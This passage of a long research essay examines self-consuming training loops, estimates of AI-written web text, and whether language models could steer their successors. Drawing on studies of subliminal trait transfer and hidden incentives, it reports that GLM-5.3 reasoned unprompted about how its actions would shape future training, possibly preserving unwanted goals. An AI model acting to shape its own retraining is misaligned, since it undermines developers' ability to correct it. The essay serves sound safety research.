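Without synthetic data, one model had a loss of about 3 on another model's specialty, where the specialist's loss was about 2. With a synthetic share of 50%, the first model's loss also fell to about 2. The models therefore gained skills that were missing from their own data, and their performance became more alike, though similar losses do not show that they wrote similar answers. The prompts for the synthetic text came from the private datasets, so some of the gain may be due to questions written by people. The setup also left out new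 human text, which a real web crawl would include.

### Networks of models

Real models are unlikely to train on equal amounts of one another's output. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) therefore describes the models as a network. The weight of each link is the share of one model's synthetic training data that comes from another.

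In the theory of Bertrand and colleagues, the best model of the real data is a fixed point of its own loop. In a network, a group of models that are each the best for their own data is generally not a fixed point, because each model also learns from models trained on different data. The group is still a fixed point if all the models share the same real data and best distribution.

Wei and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a fixed point to be stable, which is that disturbances shrink as they circulate through the network. Each model has an amplification factor, an upper estimate of how strongly a disturbance in its synthetic training data affects its next version. This factor increases with the share of synthetic data in the model's training set.

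Suppose model A trains on synthetic data only from model B, and B on synthetic data only from A. If A's factor is 1.5 and B's is 0.5, one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance by at most 0.75, so the pair is stable even though A can amplify disturbances. If the factors are 1.5 and 0.8, the product is 1.2 and stability is not guaranteed. In a larger network, the guarantee fails if any closed path has a product of 1 or more. The theorem assumes that a fixed point exists, which Wei and colleagues do not prove in general.

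They also calculate how different the models remain at the fixed point. Their measure is the variance, across models, of each model's average output. If the links are equally strong in both directions, all models have the same synthetic-to-real ratio r, and each reproduces its training mixture accurately, this variance is at most

(variance between the real datasets) / (1 + rμ)²

where μ measures how well connected the network is. It is 0 if the network splits into separate groups, and 1 if every model draws equally on all the models, including itself. With r = 1 and μ = 1, at most a quarter of the variance remains, which matches the halved gap between the two developers. If those developers took only a tenth of their synthetic data from each other, μ would be 0.2 and 83% of the gap would remain. Weak links between groups of models can therefore preserve differences that would mostly disappear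 in a well-mixed web.

To test these predictions, Wei and colleagues ran loops with four pretrained image generators. One received real pictures from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the others received only two or three classes each, such as cats and deer or dogs and frogs. The models generally became alike faster when the share of synthetic data was higher and the network linking them was denser. Models can become more alike even as the variety within each one's output grows. For example, a generator trained on cats and deer can learn from another model's pictures of dogs, which widens its range but makes the two models more similar.

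When each model trained only on its own outputs and its own real data, the differences between models did not shrink as the synthetic share rose. The researchers attribute this to unstable models rather than to useful variety, so a high diversity score can be a sign of failure. In separate loops where all four models had the full real dataset, FID got worse in every network as the synthetic share increased. On CIFAR-10, a network with shorter cycles lost less quality than a comparable one with longer cycles, but in simpler simulations short cycles sometimes sped up the decline. The damage seems to depend on which models feed one another as well as on how many links separate them.

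## What the web and released models show

Outside experiments, models train on a mix of text from people and many other models, and nobody sets the proportions. Which experimental loop this resembles depends on how much web text comes from AI and how much of that text developers train on.

### Estimates of the AI-written share

In August 2026, the Pew Research Center published *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026). They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken since January 2021 and scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with Open Pangram, a free AI detector. They counted pages that scored at least 0.2, which made up 10% of the July 2026 sample.

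Many of those pages were published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Among pages published after that, the share was 35%. This figure is less certain because only 10–15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center cautions that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached the same figure with a different method. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025 and ran the longest paragraph of each English page through a commercial detector, Pangram v3. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

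*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots scored for AI text. After correcting for detector error, Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

| Study | Pages | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
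| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new, July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, mid-2025 | Pangram v3, uncorrected | about 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new, August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for pages with English; corrected | 24% |
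| Visokay and colleagues | English only, old and new, August 2026 | The same two detectors, corrected | 33% |

All three groups' figures include pages that people wrote and AI substantially edited. These pages still contain information from their human authors, so the share of purely synthetic text is lower.

### Why the same detector gives 10% and 33%

Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues report for English pages both depend mainly on Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting the flagged share without correcting it. The usual correction is

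true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which gives the false-alarm rate. On the English benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram detected between 66% and 100% of texts with AI involvement. Even with a 66% detection rate, correcting for false alarms and missed pages raises Pew's 10% only to about 14%, so missed pages cannot explain most of the gap.

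Differences in how the two groups used the detector probably matter more. Pew scored each page's body text and chose a cutoff that matched the results of a commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other boilerplate, dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and set their own cutoff. Their version flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, several times Pew's rate, so it was more likely to label a page AI-written.

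The correction also has weak points. The range Visokay and colleagues give for their main estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, depends on assumptions about how well the detectors work on real pages. They added Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, as an independent check. But in their fitted model Binoculars flagged AI pages barely more often than human ones, so the result depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. For pages without English, the detection rate of 36% comes from a single benchmark that includes no French, Spanish or Japanese. If the detector caught AI pages on the web at twice that rate, the 17% estimate for those pages would roughly halve.

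Detectors are also much less reliable for single pages than for totals. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Because most pages are human-written, the detectors would have agreed on about 90% even if they had flagged the same numbers of pages at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged similar numbers of pages, each flagged only about 63% of the pages that the other did.

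The studies agree more closely on where AI text is rare. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Pew also found much lower rates on educational and government sites. The rate is 11.6% for the few hundred domains that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% for the small businesses, clubs and personal sites at the edge of the web.

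### The closest laboratory regime

The web keeps its older pages and gains new human ones alongside the synthetic text, so none of these estimates looks like replacement. In an accumulation experiment with equal batches, half the data are synthetic when the second model trains. The web was still less than half synthetic nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

The web is therefore best matched by accumulation with a continuing supply of new human text. The source of that text is not identified, and developers cannot reliably separate it from the rest. In Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve analysis of such a pool, errors shrink at the normal rate as long as less than half of each new batch is synthetic. Dolezal and colleagues' figure of 35% is below this limit. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by the company Graphite, which estimated that nearly half of new English articles were written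 mainly by AI, a share that stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

The match is loose, because a bell curve contains no rare words that could disappear and the theory assumes that the learner treats all data alike. On the web, people also choose which outputs to publish, and the text comes from many companies' models. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether training on such a mixture causes the same damage as training a model on output from its own line of models.

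### Why published pages are not training tokens

Developers filter web pages before training on them, so AI-written pages can make up a larger or smaller share of the training data than of the web. If 24% of pages are AI-written, a filter that keeps them half as often as human-written pages reduces their share to 14%, and one that keeps them twice as often raises it to 39%.

Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of its FineWeb corpus, by having Llama 3 grade 500,000 samples for educational value, training a small classifier on the grades, and keeping only text that scored at least 3 out of 5. This removed 92% of the corpus and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Clear, well-organised chatbot prose might pass this filter more often than personal blogs do, because a model set the standard.

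Page length matters too, because the studies count short and long pages equally, while training data is measured in tokens. Large corpora also combine many snapshots of the web. FineWeb draws on 96, most from before ChatGPT, so even a heavily synthetic recent snapshot adds only a small part of the total. Developers then mix in code, books and licensed archives, and many add synthetic text on purpose. A model's training data could therefore contain much less AI text than the web does, or much more. Outsiders cannot work out the share of AI text from web surveys without the developer's records.

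### Models trained on successive crawls

Researchers can also test the web's effect directly by training the same kind of model on snapshots from different years, as Hugging Face did in 2024. For each of the 96 snapshots, its researchers trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on separate random samples of 27 billion tokens and averaged their benchmark scores. Some snapshots produced far worse models than others, and the last few produced strong ones.

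To see whether synthetic text might be involved, Hugging Face researchers counted words and phrases that ChatGPT overuses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until the snapshot from early 2023 and then rose steeply. The researchers concluded that the additional synthetic text did not seem to harm the models drastically and might even have helped.

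This is useful evidence because the data came from the real web and passed through a real filtering process. But the AI share was still low (Visokay and colleagues put it at 7% for .com pages in early 2024), so the test cannot show what happens at today's levels. Hugging Face also could not explain why snapshots differed so much in quality, so an unrelated improvement could have hidden a small amount of harm. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for much larger training runs. Benchmark scores could also miss a loss of rare facts.

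Phrase counts are also limited because models' habits change. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases typical of AI on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Their combined frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 21 later that year, and has stayed between 23 and 28 since. Em dashes hardly increased until 2025, then doubled to 11 per 10,000 words by 2026. A count based on "delve" alone would have missed the later growth. The figures also show that the frequencies a new model learns have already moved in a consistent direction, though the early figures come from few pages and some of the increase may come from people who have picked up the models' habits.

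Another test is to remove AI text and see whether the model improves. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that screens a whole corpus by measuring its variety of vocabulary, its share of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about its predictability. A small fine-tuning experiment found no loss of accuracy from the synthetic text, so there was no damage for the screening to repair. Removing more text than was actually synthetic also risked doing harm. The contaminated corpora were made for the experiment and contained only one generation of synthetic text, so the result gives little evidence about training over many generations.

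### Whether different companies' models write alike

If models learn from a shared pool of one another's output, they should become more similar, as they did in the experiments on networks of models. Some evidence suggests that AI text is unusually uniform. Dolezal and colleagues converted web pages into numerical representations of their meaning and compared them in pairs. On a scale where identical texts score 1, pairs of AI pages had an average similarity of 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 for pairs of human pages. Months with more AI text also had more similar pages overall. The researchers found no significant trend in style, which they measured using short sequences of letters.

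Both averages are close to zero because two random web pages rarely have much in common. The difference between them could arise if people use AI mostly for certain subjects, such as product descriptions, even if the models write about each subject in varied ways.

*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing articles within the same topic. The articles were written by GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models, which come from three different companies. AI writing increased the average diversity of meaning, but for all three, the similarity scores varied less than those of human articles. Their standard deviation was lower by 0.019 for GPT, 0.020 for Llama and 0.030 for DeepSeek. The models therefore differ from human writers in the same direction, but this doesn't show that they write like one another.

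Research on AI detection also suggests that different models write alike. Myakala and colleagues rely on earlier findings that unrelated language models disagree less about how predictable a text is when it was written by AI than when it was written by a human. Each model's writing therefore seems to stay within a range that other models can easily predict. The resemblance has limits, since the detector Binoculars had more trouble with text from Anthropic's Claude than with text from GPT-4o or Gemini in tests by Dolezal and colleagues.

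Such similarities could arise because models learned from one another's output, or because they learned from the same human-written pages, which would make them alike without any loop. Other causes do not involve the web. Companies use similar network designs and similar methods to make chatbots polite and helpful, and human raters may reward the same style everywhere. Some developers deliberately train a model on a competitor's answers. Sampling settings that favour likely words also narrow every model's output. To show that the web is responsible, researchers would need to find that models become more alike as the AI-generated share of their training data rises, with the other causes held constant.

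### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether any of this amounts to model collapse depends partly on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the uses of the term in 28 earlier papers into eight definitions. They then forecast what will happen to large models trained on web data, giving more weight to studies with realistic conditions.

| Meaning of "model collapse" | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 1. Average loss on real data rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
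| 2. Average loss rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | None given |
| 3. Average loss grows without limit | Will not happen |
| 4. Variance shrinks towards zero | None given |
| 5. The scaling law changes, so extra data help at a different rate | May happen |
| 6. Separate groups in the real data vanish or merge | Will happen to an unknown extent |
| 7. Rare data disappear | Will happen to an unknown extent |
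| 8. Models produce things that the real data never contained | None given |

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that Shumailov and colleagues' experiment with OPT-125m shows no collapse in senses 3, 6 or 7, because perplexity levelled off and later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability. It does show collapse in sense 8, since later models also produced text that the first model never would have. Their reading of sense 7 is doubtful, because we would expect the share of typical text to grow if rare text were disappearing, and a stable average perplexity cannot rule that out.

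Schaeffer and colleagues mainly argue that many of the alarming results come from an unrealistic setup, in which new data replace the earlier data. After a model finishes training, they write, "the entire internet is not deleted". They list five features of actual pretraining: computing power grows, datasets grow, data quality improves, synthetic data accumulate beside real data, and the real share declines. The web surveys support the last two. In the experiments that kept earlier data, average loss usually stayed bounded, which is the basis for the first and third forecasts. Developers also already have large stored collections of human text from before 2022.

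Some reassuring results also do not fully reflect how models are trained. Bertrand and colleagues' proof that a loop can be stable assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading model trained this way. Schaeffer and colleagues' own argument covers only pretraining, whereas developers can choose mostly or entirely synthetic data for later fine-tuning. The spread of goblins through ChatGPT's answers involved outputs reused in fine-tuning.

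Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse would take far too long to matter. In the phrase-counting loop, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains grows with the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. Their argument is right for total collapse but not for the tail, because a word that occurs only once can vanish in the first generation, however large the corpus.

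Schaeffer and colleagues largely accept this reply. They warn that average loss can hide damage to rare data, expect some of the tail to disappear, and note that the harm may fall most heavily on marginalised groups. They therefore disagree with the more pessimistic researchers mainly about whether models will become useless. None of the studies of the web or released models described here measures how much of the tail has already disappeared, because that would require testing successive models on facts and phrases grouped by how rare they are in human text.

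### What rising scores can and cannot rule out

Released models have not become useless so far. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability index. The best score rose from 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, while the AI-generated share of the web was also growing quickly.

A list of record scores can only go up, so the rise alone proves little. The frequency of new records is more informative. Seven models in the list broke the record between those two, and the longest gap between records was about two months. If contaminated data were causing a general decline in new models, records should have become rare.

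The scores do not show that synthetic web text is harmless, because several other things changed at the same time. Developers may have filtered out the worst of it. They have also bought licensed text that never appeared on the open web and generated their own synthetic data, which they can check for quality as nobody does for the web. Training methods have improved too, especially reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. Any of these changes could have outweighed any harm from synthetic web text, and the models might have improved faster with cleaner text.

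The index also doesn't measure variety. A benchmark question usually has one right answer, and a model that gives that answer in the same words every time gets full marks. The same model might write a hundred versions of one plot when asked for a hundred short stories, and its score would not change.

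## Whether the loops show models steering their successors

Drift, directed bias and selection can all change a model's successors without any steering. Evidence of steering would have to show three things:

- The outputs change the successor in a specific way.
- The change survives when the successor also trains on other data.
- Something makes the model produce those outputs because of that change. It could be a training signal that depends on the successor, selection among models according to how their successors turn out, or the model's own planning.

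Collapse experiments easily meet the first condition. When Liu and Han reused a random seed, for instance, the words that the random draws favoured in one generation became more common in the next. The experiments partly meet the second condition. Political tweets in Kovač and colleagues' loops moved in a consistent direction even though the loops kept adding new human tweets. But in each loop, a single model wrote all the synthetic data, which made up a sizeable share of the training set.

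A single model's influence would be much more diluted on the web. If a model raises its use of "a storm in a teacup" from 10% to 30% and writes 1% of the next training corpus, a successor that learns frequencies exactly will use the phrase 10.2% of the time. Dilution is weaker on subjects that few others write about. If the same model writes half of all pages on an obscure subject, its successor will use the phrase 20% of the time on that subject.

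The third condition is missing. In the loop as Xie and Hu formalise it, each fit depends only on data that already exist. If two models fit those data equally well but one would lead to a better successor, the objective does not favour that one.

### Fitting the data and counting one's influence on them

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, make this difference exact. They study predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone uses a model with parameters θ, and they define two kinds of good model:

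- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model induces.
- A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it induces is lower than, or equal to, the loss of every other model on the data which that other model induces.

The first definition compares models on fixed data, while the second lets the data change with the model and so includes the model's influence on it.

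A simplified version of their coin example shows the difference between the two. A forecaster announces a probability q that a coin will land heads, and the announcement makes the actual probability of heads 0.6 + 0.2q. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between q and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

| | Forecast | Actual probability of heads | Average loss | Forecast after retraining |
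|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 75% |
| Performatively optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 | 76.7% |

The optimal forecast is too confident, but its confidence makes the coin more predictable, and that gain outweighs the error. Retraining removes the excess confidence. A forecaster who starts at the optimal 83.3% and refits to the latest flips moves to 76.7%, then 75.3%, then 75.1%, and settles at the stable forecast of 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and sharply curved enough and the data do not react too strongly to the model.

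They also show that, under similar conditions, every stable model lies close to every optimal one when the data react only weakly to the model. With stronger reactions the gap can be large. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) also note that stable models can be far from optimal and develop separate algorithms for finding the optimum. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

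The definitions also apply to a self-consuming loop, where D(θ) is the next training set. Suppose half of each training set in a fresh-data loop is real, and people write "a storm in a teacup" 10% of the time and "a fuss about nothing" otherwise. The stable model is the loop's fixed point, so it also uses the teacup phrase 10% of the time.

The model with the lowest average loss on the mixture it helps create uses the teacup only about 2.1% of the time. It predicts the human half worse, but its own half becomes so uniform that the average loss falls from 0.325 to 0.254. Ordinary retraining would raise that rate to 6% in one generation and 8% in two.

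Retraining in this loop therefore moves away from the model that makes best use of its influence. The example also shows that a loss of variety is not enough to identify steering, because a low sampling temperature would narrow a model's output even if the model never accounted for its influence on the next dataset.

### How an outer loop can reward influence

A learner can come to take account of its influence on the data it receives later, even if nobody writes that into its objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built very simple tasks to test when this happens. In each task, a learner can improve its score either by doing the task as intended or by changing its later data, so an incentive to change the data is always present. They call this incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed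 if the learner would learn to act on it.

In the first task, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the second number but removes the first number's variance from the next step's error, so it lowers the total error over the two steps if that variance exceeds 0.25.

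In the second task, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that maximises only its present reward should therefore defect every time, and one that cooperates is using its influence on its future rewards.

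Learners trained normally almost never acted on the incentive in either task. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often gave up present performance for easier data or higher rewards later. Each learner's objective was unchanged, but a learner that happened to improve its own future data scored well at the next comparison, so the outer loop copied it.

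This explanation fits most but not all of the results. The outer loop had the same effect even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so cooperation is correlated with high rewards. The same correlation led Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, to keep cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without an outer loop. A learner can therefore behave as if it were taking its influence into account when it is only treating a correlation as an effect.

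In a simulated news recommender, population-based training sped up gains in accuracy, but also changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Among learners with accuracy below 60%, however, those trained with this outer loop caused less change than those trained without it. Only relatively strong learners responded to the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. They moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner's investment in future data benefited whichever learner came next. Context swapping brought the behaviour close to ordinary levels in the two simple tasks, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting, and it did not work well in the recommender.

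Developers who train several candidate models and keep the best one also run an outer loop, but that loop would not necessarily reward models for influencing their successors. If all the candidates train on text from the same web, text that improves later models helps competing lineages as much as the lineage that produced it, much as in context swapping. The incentive to influence successors would be stronger inside a company that trains each lineage on its own earlier outputs and drops the lineages whose later models do badly. None of the collapse experiments compares lineages in this way.

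### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning shows that a model's outputs can pass on its preferences without any such incentive. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which Cloud and co-authors introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

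One reason is that a teacher and student with the same starting parameters share more than the data. Cloud and co-authors proved that a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move such a student away from the teacher by the measure on which the teacher itself trained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. The teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in its internal activations, known as a steering vector, and the student learns that vector from the numbers. (Despite the name, a steering vector involves no aim to influence later models.)

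Much of the signal can lie in simple number frequencies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, recorded how often a biased teacher started its answers with each number, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The random lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in larger OLMo models.

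Tang and colleagues also found that a preference can transfer between models without a shared starting point, although the effect is far stronger with one. They counted a transfer when a student's preference was stronger than that of every comparable student trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
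| Pythia models with different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Increase in the probability of naming the animal, from Tang and colleagues.*

It is less clear whether the channel matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. The effect weakened when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Wolves appeared in 50.4% of one student model's answers under the prompt it had trained with, but in only 12.9% with no prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues got a transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary.

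For self-consuming loops, it matters more whether a trait lasts beyond one generation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls, then used it as the first teacher in a chain of ten student generations. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on filtered number lists from the model before it. When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher mentioned owls in every answer. Across three lineages, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

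This is strong evidence for the first condition of steering, because a specific trait reached the tenth generation through data that contained no mention of it. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the filter, so other teachers might do worse. The students also trained only on answers that passed the filter, so it remains unclear whether such a trait would meet the second condition, surviving when mixed with other data.

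The experiments gave the teachers no motive to steer their students. Researchers gave the teacher its preference, and no reward depended on what the students learned. Some teachers' output even blocked their influence. When Vo and colleagues gave two teachers larger add-ons, the teachers wrote about owls in 72–83% of what were meant to be number lists. The filter removed most of those lists, and the students hardly mentioned owls.

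### Traits that grow without a plan

A trait that grew stronger in each generation might look more like steering than one that faded. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested for such growth in seven traits, including flattery, hostility to humans and a superstitious optimism called "lucky". The researchers trained a first model to show a trait, then trained each later model on text from the one before, starting from the original parameters every time. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than the first model's on a 100-point scale.

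The traits mostly faded or stayed level. In loops using free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. In one loop using answers to questions, the "lucky" trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but faded almost to zero when it had trained on 26. When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

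Traits grew reliably only in a third kind of loop, which used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to make one answer more likely than another. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues continued training the latest model, using its own answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. The training thus favoured whatever set the latest model apart from the original. That is enough to strengthen a trait in every cycle, even if no model takes later cycles into account. When each cycle restarted from the original parameters, the growth mostly disappeared.

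### A model that reasons about its own training

Planning is the remaining way to meet the third condition. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. While reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. For instance, it considered that training might reinforce a harmful action and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training.

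Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model appeared to protect what it took to be its developer's goals, but they warn that the same reasoning could preserve goals the developer does not want. Their best guess is that it grew out of reasoning about how to get reward during reinforcement learning.

Of the evidence considered here, this comes closest to the third condition, because the model considered a later effect when deciding what to do. But the report is about reasoning in test transcripts and does not show that any later model changed as a result. GLM-5.3 also considered that a developer might train directly on its actions, whereas in the loops that cause model collapse, text reaches the next model only after publication, filtering and mixing with other data. The two routes are most similar when a company reuses a model's answers as fine-tuning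 examples, as OpenAI did with the answers that mentioned goblins.

### A test that would separate the causes

No experiment described here combines all three conditions, but researchers could run one with existing methods. They would need a neutral marker, a feature that doesn't affect the text's quality. For example, each model could write 10,000 short texts that each call a quarrel overblown. At the start, 5% would use "a storm in a teacup", 5% "a tempest in a teapot" and 90% "a fuss about nothing". Each new model would train on the previous model's texts.

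Before writing its final texts, each model has a practice phase in which it writes several trial datasets, and the researchers train a temporary successor on each. The loops differ only in how the model earns a reward during practice.

| Version | Reward for each trial dataset | Change to the texts before the successor trains | Expected result if the reward produces steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | None | None | No effect from the reward |
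| Successor score | How often the temporary successor writes "storm" | None | The model writes "storm" more often |
| Shuffled score | The score of another trial dataset, chosen at random | None | Same as with no score |
| Swapped phrases | How often the temporary successor writes "storm" | "Storm" and "tempest" change places | The model writes "tempest" more often |

The last version is the most informative. Swapping the phrases will not change what the model writes if practice only strengthens a habit of writing "storm". But if the model's choice depends on how it affects its successor, the model should switch to "tempest", because that phrase now produces a successor that writes "storm".

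Random drift alone can change how often a marker appears. For a marker that appears in 5% of 10,000 texts, the standard deviation of this change is √(0.05 × 0.95/10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points per generation. The variances add up, so after ten generations the standard deviation is about √10 times as large, or 0.7 points. Drift alone would leave the marker between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of loops. The marker would reach 8% in roughly one loop in 20,000, so a rise to 8% is almost certainly not random drift.

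A rise in the marker could still come from directed bias, since a learner that raises the marker's odds by only about 5% per generation takes its frequency from 5% to 8% in ten generations. The same bias should appear in the version without a score, so the evidence of steering is the difference between the versions with and without one. With 20 loops of each version, drift gives the difference between their averages a standard error of about 0.22 points. Results from neural networks probably vary more than this from run to run, so the researchers would have to measure the spread and might need more loops.

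Selection could also produce a false positive. If the researchers trained 20 successors on separate samples and always kept the one that used "storm" most, they would be selecting for chance increases. By the same calculation, the phrase would reach almost 10% in ten generations, even though no model had learned to steer its successors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A similar method could help identify why the marker became more common.

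The researchers could test the second condition by repeating the loops with a growing share of new human text. If half of each set of 10,000 texts came from people who use the marker 5% of the time, drift would settle at about 0.25 points instead of continuing to grow. The reward's effect would also shrink, and the researchers could find the share of human text at which they no longer detect it.

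This design tests whether a training signal can produce steering. It would be a poor test of spontaneous planning, because a neutral marker gives a model no reason to prefer one successor over another. To test for spontaneous planning, researchers could use a trait that the model already tends to protect. They could tell the model in half the runs that its texts will train a successor, and in the other half that the texts will be deleted, then compare the texts.

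### Why the absence of steering so far is weak evidence

The collapse papers don't report any models steering their successors, but they probably wouldn't have even if models could do it. The training objectives did not reward influence on successors, and the models had no information that a successor existed. Many of the language models were also small and old. OPT-125m, used in the best-known experiment, could hardly have planned several training rounds ahead. In Krueger and colleagues' tasks, ordinary learners almost always behaved well until an outer training loop led them to act on an incentive that had been there from the start.

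The measurements would also have missed most forms of steering. Perplexity, FID and diversity scores summarise a model's whole output, so a deliberate change in one phrase would barely affect them. Even a direct search for a trait can fail. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, none of the 180 answers from their tenth-generation models mentioned an owl, although the models' internal activations were still shifted towards those of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added this shift to the original model's activations, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, again without a system prompt.
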